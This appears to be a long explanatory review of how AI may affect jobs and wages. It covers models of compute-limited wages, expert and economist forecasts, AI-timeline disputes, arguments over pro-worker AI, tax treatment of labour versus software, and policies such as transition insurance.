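Computing power is scarce now. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. But this scarcity may not protect wages for long, because the limit falls whenever AI gets cheaper. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each task needs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report in *Discussion* that between 2014 and 2023 such improvements did as much for language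 models as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train them.

Starting from the $3 example, the highest possible wage would change as follows:

| Change | Highest possible wage per hour |
|---|---|
| Better software halves the computing power needed | $1.50 |
| Computing power becomes twice as valuable in other uses | $6 |
| The worker moves to a task that needs ten times as much computing power | $30 |

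In Restrepo's model, an hour of human work is worth the computing power it saves. Wages would therefore do best if valuable uses for computing power grew faster than its supply, or if workers could move to tasks that still took AI a lot of computing power. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes each unit of computing power more productive. Wages then rise too, though labour's share of income still approaches zero.

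Lower prices would also help. If AI made most products much cheaper, $3 would buy more than it does today. But housing and food depend on land and energy, and people might have to compete with data centres for both.

Restrepo gives a stronger reason for optimism. He argues that the average real wage can't be lower after AGI than before, because if it were, a group of workers could form a "no-AGI zone", produce everything as they used to and earn their old wages. Some workers could still earn less than before.

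This argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. As Restrepo acknowledges, a no-AGI zone would also need resources such as land and energy, which the AGI economy might make more expensive. Restrepo also starts from an economy in which no work is automated. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today already benefit from partial automation, so full automation might leave them worse off than they are now.

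In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker in an economy without machines would earn 0.50, the same as after full automation, which agrees with Restrepo's result. But workers start at 1.40 because they already have machines that complement them, so full automation would cut their pay by almost two-thirds. A no-AGI zone would protect them from this loss only if they could bring their existing machines, such as tractors and computers, into it.

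### Which kinds of work might remain human?

In all of these models, people's prospects are bleak once AI can do every task that matters. The best objection is that AI may never reach that point, because some work has to come from a person. The usual examples are physical work, care, legal responsibility and services that customers prefer to get from people.

Physical work is hard for machines partly because skills people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, take a lot of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's analysis. If computing power has a limit, people can keep physical tasks that would take a very large amount of it to automate. If computing power grows forever, people are sure to keep work only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of it, and there is no obvious example of such a task.

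Robots are improving. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Repairing the plumbing in an old house is still much harder than succeeding in a simulation, so people could keep physical jobs for years after AI has taken over office work. But displaced office workers would compete for those jobs, which would tend to hold down pay in the ones that are easy to learn.

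Restrepo doubts that human warmth will always matter enough to protect care jobs, though many people think care needs it. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and is available at any time, and asks whether you would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The argument is persuasive for diagnosis, but less so for looking after a toddler or sitting with someone who is dying, where another person's company is a large part of what the customer pays for.

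*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will be missed. It argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of human verification, and that people will be needed to decide what AI should do, check its work and accept liability for it. The AI judge's mistakes on the Remote Labor Index show that checking is currently a bottleneck.

But this work may not grow with the economy. If AI produces 100 times as much but people need to inspect only 1% of it instead of all of it, the amount of inspection stays the same. AI may also get better at checking. And a company can accept legal liability, and insure against it, without having an employee approve every decision.

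A preference for human service could support wages more. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, who have the same protection as Go professionals. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

These jobs need not make up much of the economy. Suppose output grows tenfold and people spend a tenth of their income on services they will accept only from other people. The workers providing those services would together earn as much as the whole economy produces today, which is more than all workers earn now. Labour's share of income would be only 10%, but it would not approach zero. It does in Restrepo's model because he assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch.

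People's preference for human service is the most serious challenge to the claim that displacement must win. But nobody knows how much they would pay for it if a machine offered something better at a fraction of the price. Customers would also need an income from somewhere other than ordinary work. To preserve jobs, the preference would have to be strong and widespread, and the owners of computing power would have to spend or share enough of their income to support that demand.

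### If AI does the junior work, who becomes senior?

Another objection is that AI could disrupt the training of experts before it can do everything they do. Many experts learned their jobs by doing simple work under supervision. If AI does that work, companies may stop hiring the beginners who would have become experts. This is a practical concern because employment has fallen among young people in American occupations exposed to AI.

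Rohde warns of a future shortage of people able to repair complex systems and describes how it could happen without anyone intending it. AI produces code or reports that look like an employee's work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the employee's ability and hire fewer people. Rohde calls the result "capability debt", because the company keeps up its output today by using up skills it will need later. The paper draws on existing research and offers no new data, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how common it is.

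The economics of training make the problem worse. Suppose a company pays a junior employee $60,000 a year for work that AI could do for $5,000. Over three years of training, keeping the junior costs an extra $165,000. If the trained employee then stays for five years and is worth $40,000 a year more than their salary, the company gains $200,000, which more than covers the cost. If half of all trained employees leave for a competitor straight away, the average gain is only $100,000, and the company is better off using AI. Before AI, the junior's work covered most of the cost of training, so losing trained employees mattered less.

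The damage would also take years to appear. If companies halved their entry-level hiring today, the number of people with ten years' experience would not begin to fall for another ten years. By then, AI might be able to do the senior work too, and then companies would not need the missing experts. If AI had stopped improving before it could do that work, experienced workers would become scarce and expensive, and training more would take another decade.

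People could learn in other ways. Go professionals improved by studying with AI, and customer-support agents learned faster with an AI assistant. Medical schools and airlines already train beginners through supervised practice and simulators, without expecting the practice to make a profit. But companies have little reason to pay for such training if they expect AI to replace the experts before the beginners are ready.

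## What do experts expect, and where do they disagree?

Forecasts of what AI will do to work range from mass unemployment within a few years to record growth in jobs and pay. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the forecasters into three camps:

| Camp | What they expect | Their view of AI | Their view of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
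| Alarmed | AI replaces much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade | It will soon do most tasks in most office jobs | Employers adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs appear |
| Patient | AI displaces some workers and complements others over several decades | For at least ten years it will be unreliable and weak at long, complex tasks | Companies take years or decades to reorganise around it |
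| Excited | AI creates more work than it removes | Opinions vary | Lower costs increase demand, and new businesses hire people |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the best-known of the alarmed experts, has warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argues that earlier technologies took decades to improve and affected particular industries, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once, so they will have few other fields to move into.

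Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among those who expect AI to spread slowly. They call it a "normal technology", like electricity. Factories took more than 40 years to make full use of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings. Reliability is another obstacle to adoption. If a program is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything.

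Optimists disagree about how much help workers will need. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects markets to create new jobs on their own. David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think AI could create more work than it destroys, but only if employers and governments use it well.

The camps often draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. The patient camp expects the need to check AI's work to slow adoption, and the excited camp expects it to create jobs. If AI makes companies more profitable, the excited camp expects much of the extra profit to go to builders, therapists and hotels, while the alarmed camp expects companies to spend it on data centres and more automation.

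Some of the patient camp's evidence is out of date. In April 2026, Tawil cited a success rate of 4.17% for the best AI agent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The argument about slow adoption doesn't depend on such scores. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that self-improving AI could undermine the comparison with normal technology, but maintains that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

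### What do economists forecast?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put numbers on these expectations. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

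- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

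On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast the American economy, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI specialists, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
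| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the rapid scenario, economists expect many more people to leave the labour force than to become unemployed, so the unemployment rate could stay near 6% while millions of jobs disappeared. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in this scenario. They compare its labour force participation rate with the 59.2% that economists expect if progress is slow, when ageing would account for most of the decline. The gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of the 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they round down.

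The same forecasts imply that people who kept working would earn more on average. According to Karger and colleagues, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast. Even with labour's share at 45% instead of 50%, total pay would be about 13% higher. About 6% fewer people would share it, so pay per person in the labour force would be roughly 19% higher. Medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, and some workers could lose a lot even if average pay rose. But the typical economist seems to expect AI to displace some people and make others more valuable.

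In the rapid scenario, the AI specialists expect faster growth than the economists do, but a lower median household income. They seem to think less of the gain would reach ordinary families.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median forecasts stay within what the United States has experienced before. Economists attributed this to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. They may also have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey prominently displayed historical figures beside the questions. The sample is another weakness, since only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited ended up in it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and location, but this can't correct for every difference between people who spend eight hours on a survey and people who decline.

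The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found about a 15% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Suppose one economist expects 60% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 and another expects 50%. The second may think powerful AI is more likely, or may expect the same AI to do more damage to jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts (a measure of how widely they spread) into parts.

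About 60% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly 40% came from disagreement about the results of the same AI scenario, and only 0.2% from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. The researchers concluded that economists disagree mainly about how a given AI scenario would affect the economy.

That conclusion probably holds for the economists in the survey, but the 0.2% is misleadingly low. The calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists could appear to disagree about the economy when they actually disagreed about whether AI progress would be slow or moderate. Economists could also have imagined different levels of AI progress under "rapid", since the description set only a minimum, which AI might far exceed.

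The economists also disagreed little about how likely rapid progress was, because few of them thought it likely. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 7% to 20%. A survey with more people who expected rapid progress would have found more disagreement about AI.

A separate panel in February 2026 provided better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Its members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the survey's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

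### When could AI do all office work?

Outside the survey, people disagree much more about AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario "AI 2027". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the forecasts of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results of a panel the institute surveyed in April and May.

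| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Median of 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
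| Panel's experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

These dates refer to different achievements. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform humans on at least 90% of an occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members also had to forecast when most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, which might be later than the date it was built.

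The panel's dates are earlier than they would be without the condition "if it happens this century". The median expert saw an 80% chance of this AI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts put the probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall probabilities of 40% and 60%, so the date for an even chance would fall between those years.

The panel was too cautious about at least one short-term measure. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial with experienced programmers, also estimates the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR had measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. The experts may therefore have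 put the larger milestone too late as well, although success at software tasks falls far short of beating professionals in every office job.

Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast mainly because of another METR estimate. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), found that the company's models had gained points on a set of tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7 of the old rate, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In the most aggressive version of their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

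The calculation depends heavily on METR's assumption about how hard the test questions were. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption. If the true figure were 1.1 and AI accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.08. METR itself stressed that the 80% was very uncertain.

The group's dates have also moved a lot within a year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, still gave only even odds that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest that readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact year.

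Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up AI research enormously without much more computing power or data. If it can, each AI would find ways to build a better one, and years of progress could take months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Even if experts settled this dispute about AI, they could still disagree about what happens to jobs. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. An economist could accept their date and still expect hospitals and law firms to need many more years to reorganise.

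### Who has changed their mind?

Several economists now take the threat to jobs more seriously. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how Alex Imas of the University of Chicago changed his view in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution realised that Claude could do the basic research she used to hire students to do. Most of the economists had changed only their view of the future. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania did not think AI had hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming".

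In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its 35 staff did then. That would remove up to 70% of the posts while making the remaining ten people far more productive. This is one former manager's judgement, not an experimental result, and Furman treats whether AI *should* replace those people as a separate and more important question.

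Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll in which almost two-thirds of economists were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries over ten years. A quarter thought it would not, and fewer than a tenth thought it would. They were more worried about pay, and over half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many highly skilled workers.

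Others expect a slower and less damaging change. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but expects painful changes in particular occupations over years and probably decades. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson also thinks mass job losses are unlikely, which fits his payroll research.

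The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved in the opposite direction. His argument that AI can't learn on the job as people do supports the patient camp, and Carnegie's paper cites it. But by November he expected superintelligence by 2030, as he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He still thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that current models could automate all white-collar work, but he expects AI research to remove the limitation.

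### Who gains from a forecast?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology that he expects to displace workers. Scherer (2026) points out in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* that Anthropic has nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments and needs extraordinary revenue growth to meet them. In its IPO filing, Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. A forecast that AI can do much of this work could help persuade investors that the company will earn enough to meet its commitments.

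But the filing describes AI as making knowledge workers more productive, which is closer to complementing them than to Amodei's warning. Warning of mass job losses can also put off customers and invite regulation. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, calls such a warning an odd marketing pitch, but thinks AI companies honestly expect to make many people economically obsolete.

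Commercial interests don't all favour the same forecast. Andreessen and Vinod Khosla both invest in technology, but Andreessen predicts record job growth, while Khosla has predicted that AI will replace 80% of jobs by 2030. Erdil works for Google DeepMind but expects full automation later than the AI Futures Project does. Anton Korinek was warning about extreme outcomes long before he arranged to join Anthropic in 2026. Lifland and colleagues don't sell AI models, but they want companies to pause or slow AI development, and an early date makes that more urgent.

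A conflict of interest matters more when outsiders can't check the evidence. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence, according to 凤凰网. The most alarming of the new forecasts therefore depends partly on company data that other researchers can't examine.

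## Can AI be steered towards helping workers?

Some economists argue that AI's effect on work is partly a choice, because companies can use the same technology to replace workers or to make them more valuable. If so, the outcome depends partly on what engineers build, what managers buy and what governments tax. Critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help workers, or that employers would keep paying people once a cheaper method appeared.

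### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could answer questions so well that people would take it for a human. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that imitating people has been a goal of AI research ever since, and that too much focus on it is dangerous. A machine that copies what workers do gives employers an alternative to hiring them, but if it lets workers do something new, employers still need them.

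Workers' bargaining power depends on how much their employer needs what they know. If only a few technicians know how to keep a factory running, they can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions, because the company needs their knowledge and can't own it. Once the same knowledge is in software, the company can own and copy it, and the technicians have less to bargain with.

Brynjolfsson extends the argument to politics. A country could automate all work and share out the income, but people who lived on their share would have no labour to withhold if the machines' owners later decided to pay them less. They would be trapped, with no power and no way to get it back. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade. Economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and didn't compensate them. The comparison also gives a reason to doubt that people would be trapped,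 though, because the losers from trade could still vote, and the backlash led to import tariffs.

Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, managers and lawmakers all have reasons to favour automation. Engineers find human performance a convenient target because it proves that a task is possible. Managers can automate one task without reorganising everything around it, and can easily measure the saving. Lawmakers have taxed labour more heavily than capital.

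Brynjolfsson thinks that focusing on automation misses larger gains. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value that economies have created since then comes from new goods and services. This is a strong argument for inventing new things, but AI may be able to do the new work too, so it is a weaker argument that people will be the ones doing it.

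### Can automating one person's task help others?

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that an engineer's intention to automate a task is a poor guide to who will gain. In their model, a job combines a hard task that few people can do with an easy one that anybody can do. Automating the hard task lets many more people do the job.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A specialist does both tasks and earns $100 a day. Two other workers can do only the easy task well, so they earn $60 a day in another industry. Then a program takes over the hard task, and all three can spend the whole day on the easy one. After subtracting the cost of the program and of splitting up the job, each produces $84 worth of output. If employers compete for workers, that is what each of them earns:

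| | Daily pay before | Daily pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $100 | $84 |
| Each of the other two | $60 | $84 |
| All three together | $220 | $252 |

This good result depends on having people who are waiting to get into the job. If all three workers were already specialists, each one's pay would fall from $100 to $84, which is the Turing Trap. The result also depends on who owns the program. A monopolist could charge $24 more per worker per day, which would leave each worker with $60 and cut total pay to $180. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI's owners will have enough market power to capture the gains.

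Navigation apps let newcomers compete with experienced taxi drivers, which can create work for some and lower pay for others. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average, but there were so many more drivers that their total pay more than doubled relative to average earnings. (The paper's main text says the number of drivers rose by only about 60%, which would still mean about 30% more total pay on the same measure.) The net gain to workers was smaller, because many of the new drivers would have earned something elsewhere.

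Medicine could change in the same way. The United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2021, and 3 million for registered nurses. If AI took over diagnosis, doctors could lose the skill that sets them apart, while nurses could take on patients they now have to refer.

Augmentation can also hurt workers. Computers and the internet did things that people could not do, yet they mostly raised the pay of highly educated workers, and computers displaced clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a technology's effect on workers depends on whose skills it replaces and whose it makes more useful.

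They are persuasive about inequality, but less so about bargaining power. A driver who relies on an app is easy to replace with another driver, and driverless taxis are spreading across American cities. Automating the hard task in a job may open it to many people, but only until a machine can do the easy task too.

### What would make AI pro-worker?

Acemoglu and colleagues want more pro-worker AI. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

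Expertise pays well only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas a controller needs years of training. A tool that makes a skill common can therefore lower workers' pay even if it makes them more capable.

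Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology:

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
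| Creates new tasks for people | Fibre-optic cabling | Rises |

They consider technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks. The taxi app, by contrast, let newcomers do what experts had done, which helped the newcomers but hurt the experts.

One of their examples is an assistant that Schneider Electric developed for electricians and engineers. A technician enters photographs and a description of a broken machine. A language model compares these with a large database of equipment and known faults, then suggests what to check or try next. It also drafts maintenance reports for an engineer to correct. Engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time.

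Acemoglu and colleagues call the assistant pro-worker because it lets people take on harder repairs. But faster reports are evidence only that engineers save time, and there are no data on wages. Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to rise, but acknowledge that experienced technicians may face more competition from beginners.

Food delivery in China provides better evidence. Couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that turns their text into speech and the customer's speech into text, taking over the one task that had kept them from making full use of their other skills. Before that, they had been getting worse reviews than other couriers with similar experience. Afterwards the gap closed, and they outperformed their hearing colleagues, as expected given their greater experience.

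### Why would companies not buy such tools anyway?

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies may need encouragement to adopt tools that make workers more productive, because managers may prefer workers who are easier to replace. Suppose a company earns $100 million to divide between owners and workers, and its workers' rare skills let them claim $40 million of it. Automation that reduced the total to $90 million would still benefit the owners if it cut the workers' share to $20 million, because the owners' share would rise from $60 million to $70 million.

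They also blame AI developers, who have built their businesses around automation and whose highest goal is a machine that can do everything people can. This claim rests partly on anecdotes, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI investment goes into tools that replace workers and how much goes into tools that help them.

The paper proposes nine policies, starting with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. American public insurance programmes covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023. They could, for example, pay for care by nurses who use AI. The government has changed medical technology before. After a 2009 law offered incentives, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from roughly 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But that law sped up the adoption of a known product, and choosing a product that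 will make nurses' work more valuable is harder.

Acemoglu and colleagues would also hire more AI experts into government, fund research on how people and AI can work together, and offer prizes for good tools. They want stronger competition law, more say for workers, equal taxes on labour and equipment, and legal protection for people whose work trains AI. They would relax licensing rules that stop nurses or paralegals from doing work they could do with AI's help.

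Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that expands what workers can do tends to make their expertise less valuable. Schools have the same effect. Reading and writing paid well when few people could do them, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

The comparison with schools gives good reason not to be suspicious of tools that help beginners, but it does not prove a contradiction, because demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000.

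Gans also objects, more practically, that nobody can reliably predict which tools will have this effect. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) makes the same argument, on the grounds that millions of business decisions shape how a technology affects jobs. Gans thinks governments should first identify a harm that the market ignores, as they did with pollution. One plausible case is a company that automates to weaken its workers even though this reduces output, but a regulator would struggle to recognise this from outside.

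### Does the tax code favour software?

Using taxes to steer AI doesn't require the government to pick the right tools. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the company with employees also owes payroll tax, and its workers pay income tax.

Suppose the employees earn $100,000 each. American employers owe payroll tax of 7.65% on such salaries, so employing these people costs $107.65 million a year, before benefits. If software could do the same work for $105 million, the tax alone would make it cheaper than employing them, even though the software costs more than their salaries.

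Brynjolfsson also notes that in 2021 the top federal personal tax rate was 37% on pay but 20% on long-term capital gains, such as the profit from selling shares. This comparison overstates the difference in tax, because companies can deduct wages but must pay corporate tax on profits. At a corporate rate of 21%, $100,000 of profit leaves $79,000. If shareholders receive that as a long-term gain, they pay another $15,800. The total tax is $36,800, almost the same as the $37,000 on $100,000 of pay. Shareholders still have an advantage, because they can postpone the capital gains tax by not selling, and their heirs can avoid it.

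Taxing labour and AI equally would change a firm's choice only when the two cost about the same. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms are replacing labour with AI and estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of 20 to 25. Work that used to cost $100 would cost $4 or $5, so abolishing a 7.65% tax on labour would not save the job.

But the close decisions, where machines are barely cheaper than workers, may be most worth changing, because such machines do the most harm to total pay in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

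### Will assistants become replacements?

Competition limits how far a company can favour its workers. A company that keeps its staff while rivals use AI at a twentieth of the cost will lose customers, unless its staff produce something that customers will pay more for. *Payrolls to Prompts* cautions that its findings do not show that total demand for labour has fallen, because companies may also hire people to set up and maintain AI.

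A tool built to assist workers can later help automate their jobs. Schneider Electric's assistant learned from engineers' reports, and engineers' corrections to its drafts could help train a version that needs less correcting. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that companies increasingly train AI on their employees' expert work, and that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them.

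Their proposed legal protections could get workers paid for what they teach AI, but might not save many jobs. A company could buy the rights from a few of its best engineers, train a model on their work, and use it to replace the other engineers.

Employers can also change how they use a tool. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, guides them through their work, suggests how to remove a stubborn stain and checks the result by camera. Amazon's Flex app, by contrast, hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology, and they can't tell whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant mainly for surveillance. A subsidy for helpful software would not prevent this, but rules about monitoring might, as might giving workers a say in how employers use AI.

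### What depends on the answer?

Governments should help people learn to work with AI if it mostly makes workers more valuable. But if it mostly replaces workers, training will prepare many of them for jobs that are about to disappear, and they will need income from another source.

In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl favour training. According to IP Carrier's *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer* (2026), they see little sign that machines are replacing people on a large scale and think workers mostly use AI to get more done.

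They build two models in which AI helps people with tasks but never takes them over. In one, using AI takes special expertise. When more people have this expertise, improvements in AI raise productivity more and widen inequality less. The other is about which tasks people can do with AI's help. Productivity depends heavily on tasks that few workers can do, because these hold up the rest, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow range of tasks. For instance, a hospital with plenty of receptionists and too few radiographers would gain more from training radiographers than from giving the receptionists better software.

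These models are useful for deciding what to teach, but they can't show that training is the right response to AI, because they assume that AI does not automate tasks. *AI in Science* (2026), by the same three economists, similarly treats human judgement as indispensable for some scientific tasks.

The employment data support their reading less clearly than they did a year ago. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of young workers had grown in the occupations where people most used AI as an aid. In their August 2026 update, that link was weak enough to be due to chance, but they still found that young workers' employment had declined in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI.

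If AI does replace most workers, who owns the machines will matter more than who has the right skills. If the economy grew by 25% while labour's share of income fell from 55% to 40%, total pay would fall by 9% and income from capital would rise by two-thirds. A household that lives on wages would become poorer, while one with an average share of both wages and capital would become 25% richer.

Here is how some common proposals would fare in each case:

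| Policy | If AI mostly makes workers more valuable | If AI mostly replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Can pay off for years | Often wasted |
| Wage subsidies | Raise low pay | Help only those who still have jobs |
| Income for everyone, working or not | Expensive and less necessary | Essential for many people |
| Shared ownership of capital | Adds to wages | Replaces lost wages |
| Insurance against losing a job | Costs little, as few people claim | Helps at first, but may become unaffordable |

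### Which policies make sense either way?

Insurance is attractive because the government doesn't have to know in advance how many jobs AI will destroy. If 300,000 people a year lost their jobs and each received $30,000, the program would cost $9 billion a year. If 3 million people lost their jobs, spending would rise to $90 billion without a new law. Litan proposes a scheme of this general kind in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

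Such insurance should probably not require proof that AI caused the job loss. Equitable Growth (2026) examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, a long-running American programme for workers displaced by trade, as a precedent. But economists with millions of payroll records still can't agree on whether AI has reduced hiring, so a laid-off clerk could hardly prove that AI was the reason they lost their job.

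Governments can also direct help to the people who would find it hardest to recover from losing a job. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are poorly placed to do so because they have little savings, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are few other jobs. About 86% of this group are women. Helping them would be worthwhile even if AI raised the overall demand for labour, since some occupations would probably still shrink.

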